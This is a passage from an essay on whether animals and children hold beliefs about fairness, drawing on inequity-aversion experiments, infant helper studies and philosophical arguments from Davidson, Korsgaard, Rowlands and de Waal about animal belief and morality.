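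Both capuchin experiments may be right. Fletcher's monkeys could avoid inequality without giving anything up, whereas McAuliffe's had to give up food, and an animal might have a mild preference for equality that it won't make sacrifices for. Oberliessen and Kalenscher suggest gradually increasing how much an animal must give up for the equal option to see when it stops choosing it. For now, Fletcher's result supports a preference about what a partner gets, but not the willingness to make sacrifices that Fehr and Schmidt had in mind.

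### Getting more than a partner

Most of the evidence that animals dislike having more than a partner comes from choices like the one in the second row of the table. Oberliessen and Kalenscher list experiments in which capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees and rats tended to choose food for both animals over food for themselves alone. They count this as advantageous inequity aversion, but mention that other researchers call the same behaviour prosociality. The choice makes the rewards equal, but it also gives the partner more food than it would otherwise have had, and the animal choosing loses nothing. That animal may be trying to make the rewards equal, or it may just be feeding its partner.

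Even this tendency depends on the task. In *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior*, Drayton and Santos (2014) gave capuchins a similar choice on a touchscreen. They showed no preference for giving, though capuchins in earlier experiments had chosen to give.

Refusing a better reward looks like stronger evidence, because the animal gives something up. But *Inequity aversion in dogs* describes the chimpanzees that sometimes did this as an exception among animals, and according to Brosnan there is "limited" evidence that apes react to having more.

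Such a refusal is also hard to explain as a preference for equality. If a chimpanzee is offered a grape worth 3 while its partner gets carrot worth 1, accepting gives it a utility of $3 - 2\beta$, which is more than 1 because $\beta$ is below 1. If it refuses, it has nothing and its partner still has the carrot, so its utility is $-\alpha$, which is at most 0. Refusing reduces the gap from 2 to 1 but puts the chimpanzee behind. An animal that cared about equality would do better to take the grape and share it.

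The same goes for the responders in Bueno-Guerra and colleagues' ultimatum game. They accepted every offer that gave them nine pieces and the proposer five or six, which the researchers count as evidence against advantageous inequity aversion. But the model predicts that they would accept even if they disliked having more than the proposer, because they could remove a lead of three or four pieces only by giving up all nine of their own.

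Sharing is a better test because an animal that shares can reduce its partner's disadvantage without giving up everything. In *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, capuchins watched a companion from their group eat either a preferred food or a less preferred one, and then got food of their own that they could share. They showed no sign of distress at the unequal food, and they let the companion take some of theirs whichever kind it had eaten. If they had wanted to make up for a worse meal, they should have let the companion take more after it ate the less preferred food.

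## Does the method work on humans, who can also be asked?

Unlike a capuchin that throws its cucumber, a child who throws her half cookie can explain why. Researchers can give children a task that needs no words, infer from their behaviour what they think is fair, and compare this with what they say. If the inference often goes wrong with children, there is little reason to trust it with monkeys.

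Children's statements, like their behaviour, are only evidence of what they believe. A six-year-old has usually learned that "it's not fair" works better on adults than "I want more", and may say it even when she just wants more. But her words and her refusals can mislead for different reasons, so they are more convincing when they agree.

### Sweets on two trays

Blake and McAuliffe (2011), in *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, used a task called the Inequity Game. Two children sit facing each other across an apparatus, and an experimenter puts sweets on a tray in front of each. One child, the decider, controls two handles. The green handle tips each child's sweets into that child's own bowl. The red handle tips all the sweets into a bowl in the middle, so both children get nothing.

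Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which alpha measures how much someone minds having less and beta how much she minds having more, gives these predictions:

| Decider gets / partner gets | Utility of accepting | Utility of refusing | The model predicts refusal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 1 / 4 | 1 − 3α | 0 | Alpha is above 1/3 |
| 4 / 1 | 4 − 3β | 0 | Beta is above 4/3 |

Fehr and Schmidt keep beta below 1, so their model rules out the last row, where a child refuses four sweets because her partner would get only one. Either she minds being ahead more than they thought plausible, or she cares about something besides the sweets, such as a rule or what the other child will think of her.

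In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept an offer. In all seven societies, these children came to refuse offers that gave them less than their partner. They did so by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by ten in Mexico, in a Maya community of about 500 people. Children refused offers that gave them more than their partner only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they started several years later. Children in the other four societies may start refusing such offers as adolescents or adults, or may never do so.

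Blake and colleagues suggest that children who refuse the smaller share may be applying an early idea of fairness, mostly to themselves, or protecting their status against a competitor. When the decider refuses, she loses one sweet and her partner loses four, which a child who wants to win would accept. Earlier work had suggested that spite explains these refusals in young children. Competition might also explain why children in Mexico began refusing at a later age, since many of the pairs there already knew each other and may have felt less rivalry.

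Spite is a less likely explanation when a child gives up the larger share. Blake and colleagues suggest that she may have absorbed a norm of equality, which Western societies tend to emphasise. This could also explain the Ugandan children's refusals, since their schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, but Blake and colleagues propose this only tentatively. The child may also want a reputation as someone worth cooperating with, since her partner sits opposite her and can see which handle she pulls.

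### With nobody on the other side

The pooled animal data showed no effect of a partner beyond that of seeing better food. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov and colleagues cite two human studies that did find a partner effect. One tested adults, who worked less for a lower reward even when alone, but the drop was larger when they had a partner.

In the other study, *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (2013), McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues recruited children aged four to nine in Boston parks to play the Inequity Game with Skittles. In the first experiment, 124 pairs of children played. In the second, 201 children played alone, and the experimenter explained that the sweets on the far tray would go back in the bag. This second setup is close to the capuchins' food control, in which grapes piled up in an empty compartment.

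| Offer | A peer gets the other tray | Nobody gets the other tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | All age groups often refuse | All age groups refuse, but less often |
| 4 / 1 | Eight- and nine-year-olds refuse more than they refuse equal offers | Children rarely refuse |

Children in every age group sometimes chose no sweets over one sweet beside four that nobody would eat. The offer in this game was not unfair to anyone, so part of what looks like a protest against unfairness must be something else. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that one sweet seems worse next to four, or that the children have learned to expect equal shares from other people and misapply that expectation here.

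But children refused the 1/4 offer more often when a peer would get the four sweets than when they played alone. This is a success for the method, because it shows that comparing the two conditions can detect an interest in what others get.

Refusals of the larger share are easier to interpret, because contrast can't explain why a child would turn down four sweets when the other tray has only one. The eight- and nine-year-olds refused this offer more often with a partner than without, and the younger children did not. However, removing the partner also removes the audience, so the comparison doesn't show whether the older children thought the division was unfair or didn't want to look greedy. Using a partner who would receive the sweets later, without learning how the decider had chosen, might separate these explanations.

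The first experiment also tested whether children refuse in order to get a better offer out of the experimenter. The experimenter chose the division herself for half of the offers and drew a card to determine it for the other half. Children refused unequal offers about as often in both cases. Most of the children understood the cards, and leaving out the 24 who at first wrongly answered a question about the cards didn't change the pattern. The chimpanzees at Leipzig, by contrast, refused far more often when a human gave out the food than when a machine did.

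The decider in this game has some responsibility for an unequal division, whether somebody chose it or it came from a shuffled deck, because it goes ahead only if she pulls the green handle. She could think it wrong to accept four sweets when the other player gets one, without blaming anybody for the offer.

### Adults paid by the click

The Inequity Game is a poor check on the capuchin experiments in one respect, because a child who refuses also takes away her partner's sweets. A monkey's refusal doesn't affect its partner's grape. The children may have refused more with a partner present because refusing deprived the partner of sweets.

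Hachiga, Silberberg and colleagues (2009), in *Humans (Homo sapiens) fail to show an inequity effect*, put adults in a position more like the monkey's. A subject and a confederate of the researchers sat at computers and clicked on every 7 in a table of random numbers, for as long as they liked. The experimenter said he had decided to pay the subject 0.5 yen for each 7 and, in the unequal condition, to pay the confederate 1 yen. Nothing the subject did could change the confederate's pay. Subjects were no more likely to quit, and quit no sooner, when the confederate was paid twice as much.

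Most people would probably call this arrangement unfair if asked, but someone who knew nothing else about humans might conclude from the experiment that they don't mind unequal pay. The sums were tiny, and volunteers may keep clicking out of politeness. A monkey may also carry on for reasons unrelated to whether it minds. A null result in such a task is therefore weak evidence that an animal has no objection to inequality, and even weaker evidence that it has no beliefs about fairness.

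In a second experiment, each person first clicked on a message that switched rapidly between 0.5 and 1 yen. The click seemed to set their rate of pay, but the researchers controlled the result. This time, subjects who got 0.5 yen quit sooner if the confederate had got 1 yen than if both had got 0.5. Hachiga and colleagues conclude that a sense of control or responsibility may be critical. But the result has the same ambiguity as before, because a subject who sees someone else stop the message at 1 yen may resent him, or may just realise that she could have done better.

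### Infants and the hill

Infants, like monkeys, can't answer questions about what they believe. The best-known evidence that they judge others comes from a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes it. Infants of six and ten months watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. A helper bumped it up the hill, and a hinderer bumped it down. When the infants could reach for one of these two characters, they tended to choose the helper. They also chose a neutral character over the hinderer.

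Claim 4, that an animal judges a division wrong even when a third party is the victim, requires a response from someone with no stake in the outcome, and the infants had nothing to gain from the climb. But they could prefer the helper without judging that it acted rightly, just as a person may prefer a cheerful colleague's company without thinking that a gloomy one has done anything wrong.

Using the original videos, other researchers argued in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that conspicuous movements, rather than helping, could explain the infants' choices. The climber bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top, and infants might like whichever character they associate with the bouncing. Hamlin replied with new experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and social cues, and concluded that the infants' choices depended on whether the climber had been looking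 towards its goal.

The result itself has since become doubtful. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, received detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper and 16 the hinderer. In a related experiment with a puppet trying to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce that result and failed both times.

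By far the largest test is *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a study by 37 laboratories in the ManyBabies project. They tested 1,018 infants with the hill and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Of the infants who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper. Others saw the characters push a lifeless object, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

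If about half of the 567 infants saw the helper and hinderer, a rough 95% confidence interval for the first figure is

$$0.493 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{284}} \approx 0.435 \text{ to } 0.552$$

A preference as strong as the 75% in the box experiment is far outside this range. A weak preference, with perhaps 54% of infants choosing the helper, is not, but it would have been nearly impossible to detect with the few dozen infants a single laboratory usually tests.

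Infants may still show a preference for helpers when researchers measure it differently. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at the helper in a scene with a ball. The researchers suggest that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a less noisy measure than reaching, which gives only one forced choice per infant.

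### What a longer look means

In a typical looking-time experiment, researchers measure how long an infant watches an event before turning away. If infants look longer on average at one of two events, they must be able to tell the two apart. Researchers usually go further and infer that the infants had not expected the event they looked at longer.

*Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* summarises several experiments on unequal division. Infants aged 19 months looked longer when one of two puppets received both items than when each received one, which suggests they expected an equal division. Other experiments found similar expectations at 15 and 16 months.

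People look at things for many reasons. In the ball experiment, researchers interpreted 11-month-olds' longer looks at the helper as a sign that they liked it. The same interpretation of the puppet experiment would mean that 19-month-olds like it when one puppet gets everything. The two procedures are different, and there are decent reasons to interpret the looks differently, but those reasons can't come from the looks themselves. Researchers can at least replace the puppets with lifeless objects to check whether infants just enjoy seeing two items in a heap.

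Even if the infants really are surprised, they may only have been predicting an equal division, without thinking an unequal one wrong. A toddler who has mostly seen adults hand out one biscuit each will be surprised when they don't. Adults are surprised by good behaviour too. If a man took off his coat in the snow and gave it to a stranger, everybody in the street would look at him for a long time, but few would disapprove.

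### Asking the children

By about the age of four, children can take part in wordless tasks and also talk about fairness. Their behaviour and their words agree best when they give up an advantage. In Blake and McAuliffe's 2011 study, eight-year-olds refused offers that gave them more as well as offers that gave them less. The paper's title includes the phrase "I had so much it didn't seem fair" in quotation marks, which is apparently one child's explanation and matches this behaviour.

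Younger children's behaviour is less consistent with what they say is fair. Blake and colleagues report that American preschoolers know about norms of equal sharing but resist being worse off, even when their partner deserves more. They cite work by Smith, Blake and Harris on why young children endorse norms of fair sharing but don't follow them. A researcher who only saw a five-year-old happily accept four sweets when another child got one would conclude that she had no objection to unequal shares. But if he asked her how children should divide sweets, she might well say that everyone should get the same.

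We shouldn't dismiss what a child says because of what she does. Adults who believe that they should give more to charity often don't, and we don't usually infer that they lack the belief. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* describes a child with the larger share as facing a conflict between giving it up out of fairness and keeping it out of self-interest. Her choice shows which motive was stronger, but she may have felt both.

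When someone has the smaller share, fairness and self-interest both give them reason to complain, so their refusal is weak evidence of which motive is at work. *It's not fair* describes a dispute that arises from this problem. Economists have long treated refusals of low offers as a standard measure of concern with fairness, but some researchers argue that objecting to having less does not by itself show a sense of fairness. The refusals by children who turned down one sweet when nobody was getting the other four support the sceptics.

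Watching how children divide things among others best avoids both problems. Children of about three and a half to four, given objects to hand out to dolls, strongly prefer to give each doll one, though they neither gain nor lose by how they share them out. Even this could be a liking for neat arrangements, since a child laying the table also puts one fork at each place, but it is easy to ask a child why.

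### From children to monkeys

The same behaviour can have different causes in different species, so even if a refusal is a fairly good sign of a belief about fairness in eight-year-olds, it may not be one in monkeys. For example, people who bare their teeth are often pleased, which we can confirm by asking them. A rhesus macaque that bares its teeth at another is usually showing submission, and a researcher who relied on the human test would mistake its fear for happiness.

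Even if the causes were the same, the refusal would not be equally good evidence in both species. Suppose that 60% of individuals who think a division unfair refuse it, and that 20% of those who don't think so refuse it anyway, for reasons such as disappointment. Suppose also that 90% of eight-year-olds think the division unfair, while a researcher starts out giving a monkey a 5% chance of thinking so. (All of these figures are invented.) By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an individual that refuses thinks the division unfair is

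$$\text{child: } \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.96, \qquad \text{monkey: } \frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.14$$

The refusal raises the probability in both cases, but most of our confidence about the child comes from what we already knew about children, much of it learned by talking to them. Nobody has that kind of evidence about monkeys. The 20% figure is also a guess about how often a monkey would refuse for other reasons, and the dispute over why monkeys refuse the cucumber is largely about that number.

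Failures to find inequity aversion in other primates don't carry over neatly to humans either. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, found both aversions in the children and neither in the chimpanzees. McAuliffe's capuchins also showed neither. These results count against claim 2, because children in similar tasks do object. But *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* reports that, in a task designed for children, even human adults' rejections depend on the kind of reward offered.

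## Can a creature without language hold a moral belief?

Aristotle held that other animals use their voices only to signal pleasure and pain, while humans can use speech to tell each other what is just and unjust. A capuchin can't tell anyone that a division of food is unjust, but that doesn't settle whether it can think so. More experiments may not settle it either, because some philosophers hold that only speech could show that an animal has such a thought.

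Philosophers who doubt that a creature without language can hold a moral belief have different reasons. Donald Davidson argued that such a creature has no beliefs at all. Stephen Stich argued that our concept of belief may not properly apply to animals, because we can't say exactly what an animal believes. Christine Korsgaard's objection is only about morality. She thinks an animal may want and know things but can't ask itself whether it ought to do what it wants.

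### The missing coin

Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) starts with a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we would be right to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person who didn't know the oak's age could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. It is hard to make sense of asking which of these the dog believes. It isn't even clear that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, since that would seem to require many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

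Davidson did not think that this proved much. It suggested to him only that there probably can't be a lot of thought without language. His main argument, with its second half split in two, is this:

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
2. To have the concept of a belief, it must grasp that what it believes can differ from what is the case.
3. It can come to grasp this only by communicating in language.

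He supports step 1 with an example. A man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A creature with no beliefs might be startled, but the man is surprised, because he realises that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. According to the argument, anyone with enough beliefs to count as having any must be open to this kind of surprise.

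Step 2 is fairly uncontroversial, because a belief is the sort of thing that can be true or false. Davidson supports step 3 with an analogy. A man bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. To work out the distance, he needs a bearing from a second position. In the same way, two creatures that talk about an object must each think of it as something that is there for both of them, and so as independent of what either believes about it. But Davidson admits that he can't rule out other ways of arriving at this idea: "I confess I do not know how to show this."

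So the argument is weakest at the step that excludes animals.

### What the argument implies about children

An obvious reply is that we can explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them. Davidson agrees, but compares this to somebody who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles explaining a missile's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. She may have no better explanation, and may even be justified in giving this one, but she is wrong. Davidson grants that animals are far more like us than missiles are.

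Children are a bigger problem for the argument. It implies that a one-week-old infant has no more beliefs than a snail, which Davidson says outright and many people could accept. The implication for a three-year-old is harder to accept. She can talk, but she will usually fail the standard test of whether she understands that beliefs can be false. In this test, she watches one doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and another doll move the marble to a box. When asked where the first doll will look for the marble, she says the box. If having the concept of a belief means being able to pass this test, step 1 implies that she doesn't believe she has shoes, even when she asks for them.

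Perhaps she need only look again when her shoes aren't where she left them. Step 1 is then plausible, but step 3 isn't, because dogs also look again. Adina Roskies makes the general point in *Davidson on Believers* that the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

Adults who act without thinking are less of a problem for Davidson. He claims only that we must have the concept of belief in order to have beliefs, not that we must be aware of each belief as we act on it. A woman who absent-mindedly reaches for her keys still has that concept.

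*Animal Belief* (2000) finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends his conclusion in another way. A creature with beliefs must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and this supposedly requires language because it involves thinking about how things might have been. But an animal might conceivably show the difference in its behaviour. Suppose a monkey sees a keeper hide a grape under one of two cups, lifts a cup and finds nothing. It should try the other cup if it thinks it picked the wrong one, but look at the keeper's hands if it thinks the keeper took the grape back. A sceptic would say that the monkey had only learned two places where grapes turn up, and many variations on the test would be needed to make that explanation implausible.

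In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues that animals can think about the world but not about thoughts, because a thought has to be in words before anyone can examine it. On this view, Davidson was right that the concept of a belief requires language, but wrong that having beliefs requires the concept. A capuchin could then believe that its neighbour has a grape, but could not wonder whether this belief was true.

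Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, philosophers at Bochum, object that arguments like these over-intellectualise human belief and then hold animals to that standard. They propose instead that belief comes in degrees, from basic beliefs up to the linguistic kind Davidson had in mind, according to their abstract in Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*. The first of their four criteria for animal belief is that the animal uses information about the world flexibly, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) reported in an article with the same title. A moth that flies at every light fails this criterion. New Caledonian crows do better. When food floats out of reach in a tube of water, they push in stones until the water rises far enough.

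Requiring flexible behaviour is reasonable, and it avoids putting three-year-olds in the same category as snails. But it makes factual beliefs much easier to establish than moral ones. The crow's use of stones shows that it has some grasp of what stones do in water, because it gets the food only by using stones that raise the water. It is much less clear what flexible behaviour would show that a monkey thought a division was wrong and didn't merely dislike it.

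### Which sentence fits the monkey?

In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) complained that some philosophers think animals obviously have beliefs and others think they obviously don't. He thought the question was moot, and that learning more about animals wouldn't help, because the difficulty is with our concept of belief.

We normally describe what somebody believes with a sentence of our own, which works well when their other beliefs are much like ours. It works less well for a dog digging up a bone. "It believes there is a bone there" attributes too much to the dog, which doesn't know that bones come from skeletons, and nobody has a sentence that describes its belief exactly. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* discusses a version of this problem called the specificity argument, which holds that if an animal has no language, nobody can pin down the content of its belief precisely enough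 for it to make sense to say that the animal has one.

Choices have the same problem. In *Thought and Talk* (1975; Portuguese translation *Pensamento e Fala*, 2013), Davidson imagines a man who is offered an apple and a pear and takes the apple. He may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left, or the fruit he saw first. Further tests can make some of these explanations less likely, but it is harder to work out which options the man himself regards as the same, especially if he can't talk.

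Three sentences seem to fit the capuchin with the cucumber: it has less than its neighbour, its reward is worse than it could have been, and the division is unfair. The table shows in which cases each would be true, assuming nothing justifies the difference in rewards.

| Situation | "Less than hers" | "Worse than it could have been" | "Unfair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monkey gets cucumber and its partner gets a grape | True | True | True |
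| The monkey is alone and gets cucumber while a human holds back a grape | False | True | Arguable |
| A machine with only one grape left gives it to the partner, whose turn it is | True | False | Arguable |
| The monkey gets a grape and its partner gets cucumber | False | False | True |
| The monkey watches two others get a grape and cucumber | False | False | True |

All three sentences are true in the first row, the original inequality test, which is why the refusals fitted so many theories. The other rows separate the sentences, and researchers have already tested animals alone, with machines and with the better reward, without needing a sentence in the monkey's own words. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* draws on a similar idea, partly from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who identifies the content of a belief with the possible situations in which it would be true. If a monkey protests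 only in the first two rows, "worse than it could have been" is a decent description of what it minds, even if no English sentence is perfect.

This reply to Stich resolves much of the indeterminacy, but not the part that matters most for claim 4. Suppose a monkey protests whenever two others get unequal shares and never when they get equal ones. It might be thinking that the division is wrong, that the shares are unequal, which it happens to dislike, or that such divisions end in fights. Each of these thoughts would occur to it in the same situations. The first is moral because of how the monkey regards the inequality, and no list of situations can capture that.

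It doesn't help to say only that the monkey thinks badly *of this division*, while leaving open how it describes the division to itself. Davidson considers a similar move for the dog and the oak, and points out that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, so we would still have to say which.

Supposing that animals think in something other than sentences doesn't help much either. Starzak and Newen mention philosophers who believe that some animals represent the world with something like maps or diagrams. One map could show a monkey with three grapes and another monkey with one, and a second map could show each of them with two. But someone looking at the maps couldn't tell whether the second showed how the grapes ought to be divided, how a monkey would like them to be divided or how they were divided yesterday, unless the map-maker had some way of marking the difference.

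However, an exact match is too much to require even of people. One colleague thinks unequal bonuses are unfair, while another thinks equal bonuses would be unfair because she did most of the work. They mean somewhat different things by "unfair", yet both clearly have views about fairness. A four-year-old who says that her friend's smaller slice is unfair means something cruder than either of them. If we required an exact match, her beliefs would be as open to question as the dog's. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson even doubts whether people in antiquity who knew nothing of the solar system really believed that the earth, this earth, was flat. Most readers will be more confident that those people did believe it than they are in any theory of belief that implies otherwise.

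A rough match should be enough for the four-year-old, because her view is recognisably a crude version of an adult's view about fairness, and we can check this by asking her about other slices and other friends. A rough description of the dog's belief is also good enough to predict which tree it will bark at. But a rough match isn't enough for the monkey, because we want to know which of several roughly matching descriptions is correct, and each supports a different claim. "Less than hers" would support claim 2, "worse than it could have been" would support claim 3, and only "unfair" would support claim 4.

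### Standing back from what one wants

Even if animals have beliefs and we can say well enough what they are, Korsgaard would deny that animals have morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals quotes her as placing the essence of morality in "the ability to form and act on judgments of what we ought to do". She argues, roughly, that morality concerns duty, which is different from being nice, and that to act from duty one must be able to stand back from an inclination and ask whether it is a good reason to act. That requires being aware of one's motives as motives. Monkeys and dolphins seem to keep track of how uncertain they are, but this ability falls far short of asking whether one ought to want what one wants.

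A father whose baby cries at night and a chimpanzee whose infant whimpers may both get up out of the same tenderness. Only the father can wonder whether he should go in again or let her settle, and whether he is asking for her sake or because he wants to stay in bed. Korsgaard calls this capacity normative self-government.

Philosophers who aren't Kantians have set similar requirements. For Aristotle, an action is virtuous only if the person knows that it is virtuous and chooses it for that reason. Hume and Adam Smith based morality on feeling, which might seem more promising for animals, but they too thought that sympathy becomes moral judgement only when people correct it by taking a more general or impartial point of view.

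Korsgaard requires only the capacity to reflect on one's actions, so the usual objection that her view makes morality too intellectual isn't very strong. People who jump into rivers to save strangers often say afterwards that they didn't think about it, and nobody gives them less credit for that. But a rescuer can later wonder whether she was reckless, given that she has two children at home, and decide to act differently next time, which a dog that pulls someone out of a river can't do.

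Some researchers credit infants with a rudimentary moral sense because they seemed to prefer helpers to hinderers. Solid evidence of this would count against Korsgaard's view, since infants cannot examine their own motives, but the large ManyBabies experiment found no reliable preference. A four-year-old who insists that each doll must get one biscuit is a better counterexample. She has probably not examined her motives, and may not be able to, but it would be odd to say that she has no view about how the biscuits should be divided.

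The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also replies that Korsgaard's requirement is about what gives morality its authority, not what it takes to hold a moral belief. Kantians think that "murder is wrong" binds us because of what we would endorse on reflection. That could be true even if many people who believe that murder is wrong have never reflected on it. Similarly, proof justifies a theorem, but most people who believe Pythagoras' theorem couldn't prove it.

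This seems right, and it matters because claim 4 is about a belief. The claim requires the monkey to judge a division wrong, but not to examine its own motives or govern itself by the result. People can readily condemn others without ever examining themselves, and their condemnations are still moral beliefs. Korsgaard's argument is more persuasive against holding animals responsible for what they do than against claim 4. But it does leave a real difficulty, because if a creature can never ask whether its anger at an unequal division is justified, it is hard to say what makes that anger a judgement.

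### The wet rat

Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who thinks that animals can act for moral reasons, denies that reflection could give a creature the control over its motives that Korsgaard thinks it does. On the view he attacks, an animal that can't scrutinise its motives can't control them, so it makes no sense to say that it should resist or embrace them, and they can't be moral reasons for it. Rowlands replies that scrutiny is just more mental activity. If a person has no control over a desire, why should she have control over the thought in which she examines it? A further thought examining that one would raise the same question.

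A Kantian can answer that examining a desire differs from having a second one. Someone who notices that she wants to tell the truth only out of spite may find that the desire weakens. This shows that reflection sometimes changes what people do, as sleep and food also do, but it doesn't show that a motive must be examined to be moral.

In Rowlands's own account, whether an animal acts for a moral reason depends on what its motive responds to. In a 2015 experiment by Sato and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, rats opened a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. When food was also available, they tended to free the companion first. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to open the door faster. Suppose the companion's distress makes the helper distressed too, through a mechanism that reliably tracks distress in others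 and also produces an urge to help. Rowlands would say that the rat helps because of its companion's distress and, since that distress is bad, acts for a moral reason, even though it has never thought that distress is bad.

Susana Monsó has developed a similar view, on which the rat needs very little understanding of other minds. Emotional contagion, the automatic spread of a feeling from one animal to another, doesn't require the rat to work out what its companion is going through. Any animal that catches a feeling in this way and responds by helping could qualify.

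This test works well for people who act without reflection. The rescuer at the river acted because someone was drowning, which was a good reason whether or not she thought about it. A toddler who brings her own blanket to a crying friend also passes. A baby that cries only because the baby in the next cot is crying fails, because it has no urge to help.

But the problem of content remains, because a soaked rat may also squeal, and a mechanism that tracks companions' distress will then track squealing too. The rat that helps may only want the commotion to stop, as may the rhesus monkeys that went hungry rather than shock a companion. Its motive would then be no more moral than that of someone who shuts a window to block out a dog's barking.

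Fairness poses a bigger problem for this approach, because a division can be unfair without distressing anybody. One capuchin might happily eat its cucumber, unaware that its neighbour has been getting grapes all morning. A bystander with the rat's mechanism would have no distress to catch, so it could be very kind and still never notice anything wrong. To act for reasons of fairness in Rowlands's sense, it would need a mechanism that tracked the unfairness itself, and the rat experiment gives no evidence of one.

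Rowlands calls an animal that acts for moral reasons a moral subject, and reserves "moral agent" for those who can also deserve praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a wild chimpanzee called Duane, who tried to lead a female away from the group and, when she didn't follow, beat her and threw her out of a tree. She died of her injuries. Rowlands can say that Duane had a bad motive without blaming him. Several philosophers doubt that the distinction is sound, partly because we do blame people who act in a frustrated rage, and being overcome by emotion is a weak defence.

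### Building blocks

De Waal takes a position in between. He credits primates with empathy, sympathy and a sense of how they themselves should be treated, but thinks full morality evolved only in the human line. One of his examples is Jakie, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, whose aunt Krom had failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. After she gave up, Jakie got it down and stood it upright in front of her. De Waal takes this to mean that Jakie understood what she wanted and cared whether she got it. Chimpanzees also hug the losers of fights they took no part in.

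Even so, de Waal wrote that he was "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'", because he saw little evidence that animals judge behaviour that doesn't directly affect them. Such judgement is almost exactly what separates claim 3 from claim 4. Mary Midgley had earlier suggested that animal sympathies might be the raw material of morality, but that this material still needed intelligence, and especially speech, to give it form.

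The metaphor of building blocks can suggest more than de Waal says. A building block of morality is not a simple form of morality, and it can contribute to other things too. Sympathy, for example, may be a building block of morality and also of friendship and good nursing. Finding it in a chimpanzee supports a claim about where human morality came from, but doesn't show that the chimpanzee has even a simple morality of its own.

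Some philosophers go further than de Waal. Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, discusses the proposal by Vincent, Ring and Andrews that animals are capable of "ought-thought", a way of representing how things should be, much as memory represents how they were. If animals had this, they could mark which of two divisions was right, which a bare map cannot do. Ought-thought needn't be moral, however, because it could also represent how one ought to crack a nut.

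Sánchez complains that supporters of ought-thought don't test for it. They point to animal behaviour that resembles human behaviour governed by norms, such as chimpanzees sharing meat roughly according to who helped in the hunt, and infer that the same capacity produces it. By contrast, it is fairly clear which capacity the crows' task with the stones tests, and researchers have varied the task to see whether the explanation still holds. The criticism is fair to the evidence so far, but someone could still devise a comparable test for norms. What that test would look like is a question about behaviour more than about the nature of thought.

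### What each position allows

All these philosophers can accept claim 1, that the monkey reacts to what its partner gets, because a creature can discriminate and learn without believing anything. Davidson treats desires as dependent on beliefs, so he could accept claim 2 only if disliking having less just means being disposed to refuse. Korsgaard's argument is compatible with claims 2 and 3, provided that the expectation in claim 3 is a prediction and not a demand the animal thinks justified. "Yes" in the table means only that the position allows the claim, and the experiments would still have to support it.

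| Position | Claim 1: reacts to the partner's reward | Claim 2: dislikes having less | Claim 3: expects certain treatment and protests | Claim 4: judges the division wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes | Only as a disposition | Only as a habit | No |
| Stich | Yes | Only as a disposition | No definite answer | No definite answer |
| Bermúdez; Newen and Starzak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not ruled out |
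| Korsgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a prediction | No |
| Rowlands; Monsó | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly a moral motive, without the judgement |
| De Waal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little evidence |

These positions also differ in what could change them. If capuchins reliably protested on behalf of others who received worse rewards, de Waal would have the kind of evidence he found lacking, but Davidson would have no reason to change his mind unless the monkeys acquired language.

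## What behaviour would show a norm rather than a wish?

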